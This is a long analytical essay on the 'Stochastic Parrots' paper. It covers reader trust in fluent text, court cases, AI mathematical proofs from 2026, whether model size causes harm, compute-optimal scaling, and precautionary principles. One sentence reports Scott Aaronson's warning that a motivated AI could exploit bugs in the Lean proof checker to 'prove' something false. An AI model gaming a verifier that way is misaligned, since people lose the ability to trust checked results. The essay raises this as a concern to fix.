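In 2021 Bender and colleagues treated the conclusion about understanding as settled and focused on the reader. In the octopus story, A is fooled because people who write English sentences normally mean something by them. Readers make the same assumption about a stranger's text. They form a rough picture of who wrote it and what that person knows and wants, and they interpret the words accordingly. They cannot easily stop doing this when the text comes from a machine. On this account, the model produces its text "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic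 parrot", where "stochastic" means involving chance.

Older language models usually predicted each word from the previous five or fewer, so their text soon became incoherent and readers could tell that a machine had written it. Transformers can stay on topic for paragraphs. Bender and colleagues reproduced an exchange that Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who study extremism, had with GPT-3 about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. When asked who led the group, GPT-3 named Dmitry Utkin and added a long paragraph about his career, with dates, ranks and campaigns. Utkin was a real commander of the group, but the paragraph falsely described him as a member of the Russian parliament. A reader who knew the name was right would have had little reason to doubt the rest.

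Bender and colleagues worried that machine-written text enters conversations "without any person or entity being accountable for it". When a newspaper prints a false biography, by contrast, its editor can correct it and the subject can sue. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggested asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. They meant this question to distinguish real communicative intent from mere control over a model's topic or style. The question also points to a remedy, since a company can take responsibility for a model's statements whether or not the model understands them.

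### From misplaced trust to harm

The paper's most concrete case is the wrongful arrest of a Palestinian man in 2017. He had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and the site's translation software turned this into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police treated the software's words as his and arrested him.

Bender and colleagues thought that larger models could make such mistakes harder to notice. Clumsy wording is a sign to readers that a translation may be wrong, and they cite research in which readers judged more fluent translations to be more accurate. But the arrest happened before any of the large models in their table existed, so it is evidence that people trust bad translations but not that larger models make the problem worse. A better model would probably have translated the greeting correctly, and an officer who read Arabic could have prevented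 the arrest whichever model was used.

In deliberate misuse, somebody does intend the effect of the text and hides behind invented authors. McGuffie and Newhouse found that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a message board with such text, so that a newcomer feels surrounded by people who think the same way. The harm would fall first on the people recruited and then, probably more severely, on the victims of any violence they committed. It would make no difference to the victims whether the model understood its own text. The study did not show that anyone had joined a group because of such text.

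The paper also mentions more ordinary uses, including services that write students' essays and a GPT-3 program that someone ran on Reddit in 2020. Each text may do little damage, but a model can produce enormous numbers of them at almost no cost. Some will also end up in later models' training data, along with any prejudices they contain. Bender and colleagues considered biased classification especially harmful because it is hard to see. When a model sorts job applications, neither the employer nor the applicant reads any text that might look suspicious.

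A simple formula helps to separate the effects of quality and volume:

Unnoticed errors = texts × share with an error × share of errors that readers miss

A language model can become more reliable and still mislead more people, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of an older model's answers are wrong and readers catch half of the mistakes, so they miss 5 errors in every 100 answers. A newer model is wrong only 2% of the time, but it writes so well that readers catch just a tenth of its mistakes. They now miss 1.8 errors per 100 answers, so each answer is safer. But if people also ask ten times as many questions, they miss 18 errors for every 5 they missed before.

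Court cases since 2021 support the claim about trust and show its limits. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and received a false confirmation. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

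In both cases, somebody trusted fluent text too much, and a person or company was held legally responsible. Legal liability works when there is an identifiable lawyer or airline, but it does little about anonymous message board posts, where nobody knows whom to sue.

### What models could do by late 2026

Models now produce new mathematics at the highest level. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) lists the main results of 2026. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven problems that each carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October, the company released solutions to hundreds of other open problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports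 377 results, and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts. One of them proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have since worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as if they had been placed at random. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved a generalised version with the company's model Claude. He published the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. In a post ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist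 Scott Aaronson (2026) reported the news and wrote that his nine-year-old son was no longer surprised by such things.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. Many researchers regard it as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. On the same day three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points of a network. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI". The three had checked the work, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, also a computer scientist, had once spent about two years on the problem.

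The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic, called the Riemann result amazing but warned against giving the model all the credit. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge guided the work over months, and he doubts that current AI could have done it alone. This description fits that proof but not all the others. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article that Torres summarises.

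### What the proofs mean for understanding and trust

Mathematics is a fair test of the claim about understanding by Bender and Koller's own standards, because they allowed that language can be about abstract worlds and treated arithmetic as one of them. The octopus in their thought experiment could only reuse replies it had seen to similar messages. They argued that this would eventually fail, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. A model that answers a question nobody has answered before is doing something the octopus could not do.

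But the models behind these proofs did not learn from text alone. Post-training now includes both human ratings and problems whose answers software can check. When Lean accepts or rejects a step, the model gets a signal from outside the text, much like the unit tests in the Java example. The strict claim of 2020 could therefore still be true of a model trained only on text, but it doesn't cover the models people use in 2026, and it gives little reason to think a large language model is a bad starting point for a system that handles meaning.

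Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof that people could read, but it ran to over 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". No one can vouch for every step, but mathematicians accept the result because they have checked it by other means. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the statement experts had agreed on, and several checking programs, some written independently in other programming languages, found the proof valid.

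Aaronson notes that several AI mathematical results have needed retraction, but none that had a Lean certificate. Even specialists sometimes believed a convincing but faulty argument. He also warns that Lean has bugs that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit to "prove" something false, and he wants them fixed urgently. No equivalent of Lean exists for a biography, a translated greeting or a summary of the law, so readers still have to rely on whoever published the text.

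De Toffoli and Duede object to the Riemann proof for a different reason. They think a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that this one fails on both counts, although nobody has found a mistake in it. Their concern is that human readers don't understand the proof, whereas Bender and Koller had complained that the model does not understand.

### Whether research on large models was a dead end

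Bender and colleagues asked whether the field learns anything about building machines that understand language when a large model can "cheat its way through tests", or whether it has been "led down the garden path". They had evidence that some of the apparent progress did not come from understanding. In one study, BERT did surprisingly well at judging arguments, but its score fell to the level of guessing when the researchers changed the test so that single words like "not" no longer gave the answer away.

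"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also raised concerns about how researchers spent their time. In a sample of papers from three leading conferences since 2018, about 26% cited BERT. Effort spent raising its scores, or writing new tests after models had beaten the old ones, was not available for methods designed to capture meaning or for technology that works with small, carefully chosen datasets. Bender and Koller had compared the field to a climber who makes steady progress up a hill without knowing whether it is the right one.

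This has turned out to be a poor forecast of capability. A model cannot solve an open problem by picking up clues to the expected answer, because nobody has written that answer down. Further training and tools such as Lean contributed to the results of 2026, as did the number of parameters. But developers added that training and those tools to large language models, which proved to be a far better foundation than critics of scaling expected.

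The complaint about lost opportunities is harder to judge, because nobody can know how the past five years would have gone if the money had been spent differently. Part of it is still persuasive. The paper cites an estimate that over 90% of the world's languages, with more than a billion speakers in total, had little or no support from language technology. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not help these speakers, though GShard shows that large models can sometimes help with smaller languages.

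Bender and colleagues also recalled a warning by Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of information retrieval, that researchers who use language models may be treating them as "just some convenient technology" and giving up on theoretical insight. A linguist who wants to know how people understand sentences may still learn little from a model that does something similar by unknown means, though engineers and their customers have less reason to mind.

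### The dispute over the phrase

Some readers missed the irony in Aaronson's title and scolded him for insulting models that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. By then, two of the paper's authors had published explanations of the phrase.

Margaret Mitchell wrote in the title of a March 2026 essay that AI is not a stochastic parrot. She distinguishes a language model from an AI system, a larger product that contains one, and applies the phrase only to the model. She uses "parroting" to mean that a model learns by following text piece by piece and being rewarded for predicting the next piece, not that it repeats whole passages word for word. She also defends the phrase as a warning against the common mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language.

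Under Mitchell's distinction, many counterexamples to the phrase no longer apply, because the systems that prove theorems contain more than a language model. But the phrase then has little bearing on the products most people use. The distinction also doesn't settle which part of a system deserves the credit, because when a model is paired with a proof checker, the model produces the ideas and the checker only accepts or rejects them.

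Emily Bender wrote in May 2026 that the phrase is a description, not a hypothesis, so later results could not confirm or refute it. In a January article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she had argued that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. On that view, anyone who credits a result to "AI" should first work out what the model, the other software and the people each contributed.

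Descriptions can be wrong, though, and "without any reference to meaning" is a substantial claim about a machine. If nothing a model achieved could count against the phrase, it gives no reason to expect research on these models to fail. Bender can treat the phrase as pure description or use it to support the claim about research, but it is hard to see how she could do both.

The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio is sympathetic to the paper and went through the passage sentence by sentence. Salvaggio (2026) understands a stochastic parrot as a system that writes fluently without informed intention or accountability. A model that looks up a timetable can tell a traveller whether the train has left, but he thinks this only makes the model more useful and doesn't change what its text means. He finds it hardest to accept the statement that generated text is not grounded in any model of the reader's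 state of mind, since companies use human ratings to adjust the text to an imagined reader. In *on flocks*, he explains that he is also "stepping back" from the metaphor for systems in which several AI agents work together, which he prefers to call "stochastic flocks".

Critics answer that the phrase bundles several claims, and that its defenders can retreat from one to another without saying so. Someone may begin by saying that a model only strings together familiar phrases. Shown a new proof, the same person may reply that the model cannot take responsibility for it. The reply may be correct, but it concerns the model's place in society and not its abilities. Separating the claims also shows which of them the argument about harm requires:

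| What people mean by the phrase | Evidence by late 2026 | Does the harm argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model only recombines familiar phrases | Refuted by solutions to problems nobody had solved | No |
| Its skill fails on unfamiliar problems | Refuted for much of mathematics, unsettled elsewhere | Only where the harm comes from mistakes |
| It does not grasp what words refer to | Depends on the definition, and current models learn from more than text | No |
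| Readers trust fluent text too much | Supported by the arrest and the invented court cases | Yes |
| Nobody answers for the text | True of anonymous posts, often false where a company can be sued | Yes, for harms that liability would prevent or repair |
| Research on large models leads nowhere | Refuted as a forecast about capability | No, but it affects whether the harms are worth accepting |

These harms can occur whether or not a model understands language, as long as people believe the text and the person harmed cannot hold anyone to account. The police would have made the same mistake if the translation software had understood Arabic well but made one error. A model that understood conspiracy theories would be more useful to extremists.

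### Harms weighed against benefits

Bender and colleagues asked researchers to consider "whether the benefits outweigh the risks". The claim about research strongly affects this judgement, because if large models only get better at tests that measure little, their benefits are small and even moderate harms are a good reason to stop enlarging them. In 2021 this was a defensible view of GPT-3, which had few proven uses.

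The paper did discuss one benefit at some length. Larger language models had helped improve speech recognition, which provides automatic captions for deaf people. Bender and colleagues replied that the largest models were too slow for live captions and that researchers could look for other ways to improve captions. If large models proved essential, developers could try to keep them for this purpose while limiting their use for generating text. This kind of reply works for a single application with plausible substitutes, but less well for a model that also writes software and proves theorems, because no known alternative does all of these things.

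The value of the new benefits is debatable. Mathematicians may need years to learn anything from the Riemann proof, and Marcus doubts that the result is especially useful. The people who benefit are also often not the people who are harmed, so a large total benefit does not answer the complaint of someone arrested over a bad translation. But that benefit does make it harder to justify stopping the development of larger models for his sake, when police could have a person check translations before making an arrest.

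The better a model writes and argues, the more people will rely on it without checking, and the more useful it becomes to someone who wants to deceive them. Critics who doubted that the models could do much had little reason to dwell on risks that grow with ability. Many of them later disagreed with the people who called for a pause in training, again over how capable the models were.

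## Whether size itself causes the harms

The Stochastic Parrots paper is subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" In his January 2021 essay, Goldberg complained that the paper leaves this question unanswered. He also thought it was the wrong question, because the dangers the paper describes apply to language models of any size.

### Goldberg's objection

Goldberg sorted the paper's concerns into three groups: the environmental cost of training, training data that nobody can survey, and models that repeat the faults in their data. He saw the first as a matter of efficiency, and the other two as matters of the quality of the data and the output.

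A small model can still waste energy. Some models, including ALBERT, one of the smaller ones that Bender and colleagues list, reuse the same parameters in several layers, which lowers the parameter count but leaves the computation high. If small models also do their job less well, people get less in return for the energy. Many small models may also use more energy together than one large one. A developer can train a small model on bad text just as easily as a large one, and it can turn out just as racist or sexist. Nobody can explain a small model's answers by looking at its parameters, either.

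Goldberg worried that the public might conclude that small models were safe and use them carelessly. Newspapers and people online were already equating danger with size, and some were calling for regulation of model size.

Most of the evidence on bias and trust supports his view. GPT-1 did worse than the far larger GPT-3 on a test of toxic output, and the Palestinian man's arrest came before any of the large models in the paper. But Bender and colleagues never called small models safe.

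Goldberg also overstated his case when he wrote that "not a single criticism or concern" in the paper is about model size. The paper says that larger models leak more of their training text than smaller ones, and it connects this risk to "extremely large numbers of parameters".

### Lissack's complaint about missing benefits

Michael Lissack, a philosopher of science at Tongji University in Shanghai, wrote a harsher critique that month, *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), based on a leaked draft. He welcomed the question of whether bigger is better and agreed that the public needs warnings about fluent text. His main complaint was that the draft listed harms "as if benefits did not matter". It gave the emissions of a training run but not how often such runs happen or what people gain from them. Without that information, a reader cannot judge whether the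 emissions are too high. If he is right, anyone who calls a model too big must also say what the extra size is for.

Lissack also listed twelve assumptions that he thought the authors should have stated openly. One, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls, is that an action is fair only if it also benefits the worst-off. Others are that nothing can offset environmental harm, and that there are people wise enough to choose a model's training data. He thought hand-picked data leaves a model poorly prepared for the unexpected, and that using such a model to monitor scientists' discussions could suppress unwelcome ideas.

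The complaint about benefits is fair, and it partly applies to the published version, which discusses only one benefit at any length. Some of the twelve assumptions are more extreme than anything in that version. For example, the published version recommends weighing energy use against performance, which would be pointless if no environmental harm were ever acceptable. Lissack also compared the paper's one-sidedness to the work of Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented his data. The comparison is unjust because readers can look up and dispute the paper's sources. Lissack disclosed that he had publicly supported Gebru's separation from Google.

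Goldberg had made a milder charge of one-sidedness. A commenter under his essay replied that most research on language models assumes, without saying so, that bigger is better, and that nobody criticises those papers for leaving out the other side.

### What the authors meant by size

Gebru replied to Goldberg on social media that the paper counts training data as part of a model's size. The text supports her. Its first sentence measures size "by the number of parameters and size of training data". It later says that language models differ in the size of their datasets and in "the spheres of influence they can possibly affect", and that growth in both has brought new kinds of risk. So the paper uses "size" to mean at least parameters, data and reach.

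Goldberg answered in an update the day after he published the essay. He wrote that even on Gebru's definition, the paper shows only that size is not enough to make a dataset diverse or good, not that size is bad. A survey of a million people can be as unrepresentative as a survey of a thousand, but that is a reason to choose respondents better, not to ask fewer people. He saw no reason to expect a large amount of good text to be worse than a small amount. He allowed that quality might fall beyond some point, but said researchers would have to test this.

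Goldberg's logic is sound, but it leaves out a practical difficulty. Choosing and describing text takes work, so a laboratory on a fixed budget can collect more only by taking less care over each item. Goldberg conceded that large amounts of good data might be hard to collect and called this a challenge, while Bender and colleagues treated it as a reason to collect less.

The commenter DeNeutoy accepted Goldberg's point about the environment but argued that size makes a model harder to understand. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results, is one of the easiest kinds to interpret, but one with a billion such numbers would still be extremely difficult. If a language model with just 100 parameters wrote as well as GPT-3, he argued, researchers could learn a great deal about it by brute force. He added that outsiders need several GPUs just to run many of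 the larger models, which discourages research into their biases.

The thought experiment shows that size matters somewhere between a hundred parameters and a billion. It is less relevant to the models in dispute, because BERT, with 340 million, was already far too large for anyone to inspect number by number. The point about expense is stronger, but DeNeutoy recognised a limit to it when he mentioned that companies also keep models to themselves. Outsiders could not read GPT-3's training data, for example, however much hardware they had.

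### What each harm grows with

Parameters, data, computing and users can all grow separately, so it helps to ask which of them each harm depends on.

| Harm | Grows mainly with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from training | Total computing | Patterson and colleagues put Meena's energy use above that of Switch Transformer, which has over 500 times as many parameters |
| Emissions from use | Number of users | A billion short requests a day use as much energy as GPT-3's training in under a week |
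| Costs that shut out other researchers | Total computing | Academics and Google's own researchers agreed that expensive training does this |
| Leaks of memorised text | Parameters | Carlini and colleagues drew more text out of larger models trained on the same data |
| Dangerous items that nobody has found | Amount of data | LAION-5B had about 1,000 known abuse images among 5.8 billion |
| No general description of the data | None of these | A small team described C4, while many companies withhold what they know |
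| Prejudice in the output | None of these consistently | Choice of text and post-training often mattered more than size |
| Outdated views (value lock) | None of these | The age of the training text matters most |
| Misplaced trust in fluent text | Number of users | Police believed a bad translation before the largest models existed |
| Mass-produced propaganda | None of these | One group can fill a message board if each text costs almost nothing |

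Memorisation is the only harm here that depends mainly on the number of parameters, and even it can be reduced by more training data. *Hubble* (2025) planted the same sensitive passages in the training data of several models. Models with 8 billion parameters memorised passages after fewer repetitions than models with 1 billion. But a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less of the planted text than one of equal size trained on 100 billion, because the passages made up a smaller share of its training data. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. If both parameters and data were limited, the limit on data would therefore partly offset the reduction in memorisation from the limit on parameters.

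The results for whole families of models are less consistent. Chen and colleagues found that a more capable model does not necessarily memorise a larger share of its training text. Newer models have still memorised more passages in total, though developers have tried to remove repeated text.

In 2021 these quantities were already starting to vary separately, though they were easy to treat as one because a laboratory with more money usually bought more of each.

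### Why one number makes a poor limit

A 2021 ban on models with more than 100 billion parameters would have prohibited Switch-C, which has 1.57 trillion, but allowed the largest version of T5, which has 11 billion. According to Fedus and colleagues, T5 needs 6.3 trillion arithmetic operations to process one sequence of text. Switch-C needs 890 billion, about a seventh as many, because it uses only a small part of its network on each token. Switch-C also predicted text better after the same number of training steps.

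A size limit on the models that companies release could also fail to cover the larger models used to train them. Fedus and colleagues trained a small model to imitate one with 14.7 billion parameters. The small model was about 99% smaller but kept 28% of the larger model's advantage over an ordinary model of the same size as the small one.

In 2022 the parameter count became a worse guide still. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a laboratory should divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and fitted their results to this formula:

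L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never completely predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little training text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so enlarging a model without adding training text reduces the loss by less and less.

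Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of computing, doubling the parameters means halving the text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways, and each time found that parameters and text should grow about equally. A laboratory with ten times the computing power should make both about three times larger. Kaplan's team at OpenAI had recommended using most of the increase for a larger model. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the difference to OpenAI's reliance on the early stages of training runs, which made large models with short training look better than they were.

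Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result on a model called Chinchilla, using as much computing as an earlier model, Gopher, had needed:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat both of the others, and a model with 530 billion parameters, on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher.

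Under a limit on parameters, Chinchilla would have looked much safer than GPT-3 because it has only 40% as many. Its smaller size also makes it cheaper to run and probably reduces memorisation. But by the formula above, its training took nearly twice as much computing as GPT-3's, and it used almost five times as much text. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to use no more text than they could document within their budget. Chinchilla therefore made Gebru's broader definition of size more useful, because a laboratory that followed its example would ease one of her group's concerns while making another worse.

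The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of training compute. A company that expects many users has a reason to train an even smaller model for longer, because each request then costs less. The most widely used model therefore need not be the one with the most parameters.

A limit on total computing would have avoided the mistakes about Switch-C and Chinchilla, but it would soon have gone out of date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question. The estimated price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given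 score, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of between 5-fold and 10-fold a year.

These are prices, and they don't translate directly into computing. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of ability before competitors catch up. One reader asked how much of the fall comes from investors covering the companies' losses. Another pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval, which probably get cheaper much more slowly. A fixed limit on computing would therefore go out of date more slowly than the 13-fold figure suggests. It would still eventually allow models that its drafters meant to stop, because newer models can do more with the same computing, as Chinchilla did when it outperformed Gopher.

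Total computing has not fallen as results have become cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

The falling price strengthens Goldberg's objection on propaganda, because an extremist who wants text as good as GPT-3's no longer needs a very large model. The rising totals support Bender and colleagues on energy and on the concentration of research in a few companies.

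### The strongest claim about size that survives

When a company scales up its models without putting more effort into checking them, each fault can affect more people, and fewer outsiders have the means to find it. This claim is easier to defend than the broader claim that size itself causes harm, because larger models are not always more harmful than smaller ones and the evidence does not establish any parameter count as too high.

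Each part of this has some support. Larger models memorise more of the same text, and a larger dataset can hide more items that are rare but dangerous. Few universities could afford even a small fraction of what Anthropic spends in a quarter, so outsiders depend on models they could not have built and often cannot inspect. Reach matters most, and Goldberg did not discuss this part of the paper's idea of size. A small model can have many users too, but companies pay for larger ones mainly because these can do more kinds of work for more people.

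The claim could be true even if larger models are no more prejudiced than smaller ones. If one employer's software marks down an applicant for her dialect, she can apply to another employer, but if every employer in her field uses the same model, she will meet the same prejudice each time.

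## What the critics asked for and how strong a precaution it was

In the Stochastic Parrots paper, Bender and colleagues asked researchers to plan more carefully before building a dataset or a model, and suggested how. They did not propose a maximum size for language models.

### The recommendations

They wanted researchers to do five things:

1. Work out the environmental and financial costs of a model before deciding to build it, and count efficiency when judging the result.
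2. Choose training text to suit the task instead of taking whatever is easy to scrape, and collect no more than the project can afford to document.
3. Imagine in advance how the project could fail, in an exercise called a pre-mortem.
4. Find out whom the system will affect and design it around what those people value, using a set of methods called value sensitive design.
5. Put more effort into techniques that need less data, and into understanding how models do their tasks, rather than into higher benchmark scores.

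They also asked researchers to look into dual use, which means that a tool made for a good purpose can serve a bad one.

Of the five recommendations, only the documentation rule sets a limit, because a project must stop collecting text when it runs out of money to document it. A laboratory could follow the other four conscientiously and still build the larger model. The recommendations were addressed to researchers in natural language processing, although by 2021 company managers were deciding how much computing to buy for the largest models.

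### How pre-mortems and value sensitive design work

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the pre-mortem for business projects. Before work starts, the leader asks the team to suppose that the project has failed badly. Each member writes down what could have caused the failure, and the team then changes the plan to guard against those causes. People with doubts can raise them without seeming disloyal, because everyone has been told to assume the project failed. Bender and colleagues also liked the method because it makes a team consider alternatives to its plan. Researchers usually report a model's average scores and some hand-picked good examples, and a pre-mortem makes them think about its worst results too.

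Suppose the makers of Facebook's translation software had held a pre-mortem, and someone had proposed a wrongful arrest as the failure. Working backwards, the team might have traced it to a mistranslated greeting, the lack of a warning that the translation was doubtful, and a police officer who could not read Arabic. They could then have added such a warning, whatever the size of the model. But in a pre-mortem, a team can find only the failures its members can imagine, and engineers who had never dealt with the Israeli police might not have thought of this one.

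In value sensitive design, designers consult people outside their team. Batya Friedman, who proposed data statements with Bender, developed the method with colleagues from the 1990s onwards. Designers begin by listing direct stakeholders, who will use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who will be affected when others use it. For software that sorts job applications, the recruiter is a direct stakeholder and the applicant an indirect one. The designers work with both groups to find out what they value, then try to build a system that supports those values.

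Bender and colleagues mention three techniques for anticipating a system's effects. Envisioning cards carry questions that prompt designers to think about, for example, what a system might do over many years. Value scenarios are short stories about life with the system in wide use, including the harm it might do. Panels of "experiential experts" are made up of people who have lived with a problem. A panel of job applicants who speak African American English might have asked how hiring software treats their dialect, years before researchers tested for this.

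Both methods take time, and the authors wanted researchers to use them early, because someone already committed to an idea is less likely to give it up when evidence of harm appears.

Value sensitive design is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because almost everyone is a stakeholder. Bender and colleagues answer that developers can still learn a lot by studying the most likely uses. Bender went further in a January 2022 interview, saying that anyone who builds a system for every situation takes on the "impossible task" of making it fair in all of them, and that it is better to build for a particular community and purpose. If she is right, value sensitive design counts against general-purpose models of any size, which is a more radical conclusion than the paper draws from it.

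### Where the wording is stronger

In one passage, Bender and colleagues advocate that the field "backs off from the path of ever larger LMs" and ask what some groups would lose if it did. In the conclusion, they ask researchers to weigh the risks "while pursuing this research direction", which assumes that models will keep growing. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the first makes the paper seem much more radical than the second does.

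The critics also call work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". Lawyers use "bright line" for a rule so clear that applying it takes no judgement, so the phrase sounds like a prohibition. But in the same sentence the critics ask only that people understand and model the effects of such work in order to block foreseeable harm. This condition depends on what the software does, not on its size. It would apply to a small chatbot that passes for a person, but not to a huge model that only helps to transcribe speech.

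Bender and colleagues do not propose a ban, a deadline, a size threshold or an enforcement body. They mention regulation only to ask whether any policy could effectively govern the use of large models. In the 2022 interview, Bender called her field "weirdly unregulated" compared with other kinds of engineering and said there was more work to do on licensing. She also relayed law professor Ryan Calo's advice that rules should cover what a technology allows people to do, because the techniques keep changing. A cap on parameters would have been a rule about technique, and two months after the interview Chinchilla appeared, which did better than GPT-3 with fewer than half the parameters.

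### The four parts of a precautionary rule

The philosopher Per Sandin provides a way to compare this advice with other calls for caution. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, Sandin (2004) explains that many versions of the precautionary principle have the same four parts: a threat, uncertainty about it, an action required in response, and a command, which can range from "must" to "may". In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) say that anyone applying such a rule has to specify which hazards it covers, how much evidence triggers it, what measures it calls for and how binding they are.

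Two statements from environmental policy often serve as examples of weaker and stronger rules. Governments adopted the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* at a United Nations conference in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread Statement in 1998, and the Science and Environmental Health Network bases its work on it.

| Part | Rio Declaration | Wingspread Statement | Stochastic Parrots paper |
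|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to human health or the environment | Emissions, prejudice, deception, leaks, unequal access, wasted research effort |
| Uncertainty | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established | No level of evidence stated |
| Action | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures | Costing, documentation, pre-mortems, consultation, other research |
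| Command | Uncertainty "shall not" be a reason for delay | Measures "should" be taken, and the proponent bears the burden of proof | "We urge", "we advocate", "we call on" |

Sandin points out that the Rio text is a rule about arguments. It rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but a government can still do nothing for some other reason. Bender and colleagues ask for more than the governments at Rio agreed to, because they call for specific actions and do not limit themselves to serious or irreversible damage, though they can only try to persuade others to act.

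The critics' advice most resembles a less famous part of the Wingspread Statement, which calls for an open process that includes the people affected and examines every alternative, including not going ahead. Value sensitive design includes the people affected, and Bender and colleagues consider the option of not going ahead when they ask whether the field or the public needs larger language models at all.

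In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2003) describes several versions of the principle. The weakest is only that uncertainty should not prevent regulation. The strongest prohibits an activity unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk. He also imagines a disclosure version, in which anyone who exposes others to a possible risk must give them the relevant information. The recommendations on documentation come closest to this one. Overall, Bender and colleagues ask for a lot of investigation but leave researchers free to decide what to do about the results.

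### Known costs and suspected ones

When the evidence of harm is conclusive, Sandin and colleagues call action against it prevention rather than precaution. In Sandin's example, a stunt pilot who wears a parachute and hopes not to need it is taking a precaution, but someone who wears one to jump out of an aeroplane at 13,000 feet is not, because they would almost certainly die without it. He also quotes researchers who deny that restrictions on TBT, a chemical in ships' paint, were precautionary, because the restrictions came after extensive documentation of the damage to wildlife.

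By this test, much of the 2021 case was not about precaution. Training used a lot of electricity and cost more than most academics could afford. GPT-3 had produced abusive text in experiments, and GPT-2 had given out a real person's telephone number. Researchers disagreed about how large some of these problems were, but nobody needed a special principle to justify counting them. But ordinary weighing includes the benefits too, so Lissack's complaint that the draft left them out damages this part of the case most.

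Other harms were still suspicions in 2021. Nobody had shown that models were holding back social change, or that extremists had recruited anyone with generated text. The worry that readers would trust machine-written text was also largely a forecast. In an October 2024 interview, which Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) published as *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender recalled that she and her 2021 co-authors thought they were "on thin ice" in raising it. In late 2020 most people used language models as parts of larger systems, such as transcription software, in which the content still came from the speaker. OpenAI had begun to use its models to write text, and the co-authors were considering what would happen if others did the same.

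Within two years ChatGPT had made text generation the best-known use of language models, and lawyers were soon citing court cases that it had made up. The critics' most speculative worry had become one of their best supported, although their most precise figure, the 284 tonnes, was 88 times too high. This gives some support to acting on well-reasoned suspicions. But one good forecast does not confirm the others, and the warning that research on large models might lead nowhere proved a poor forecast.

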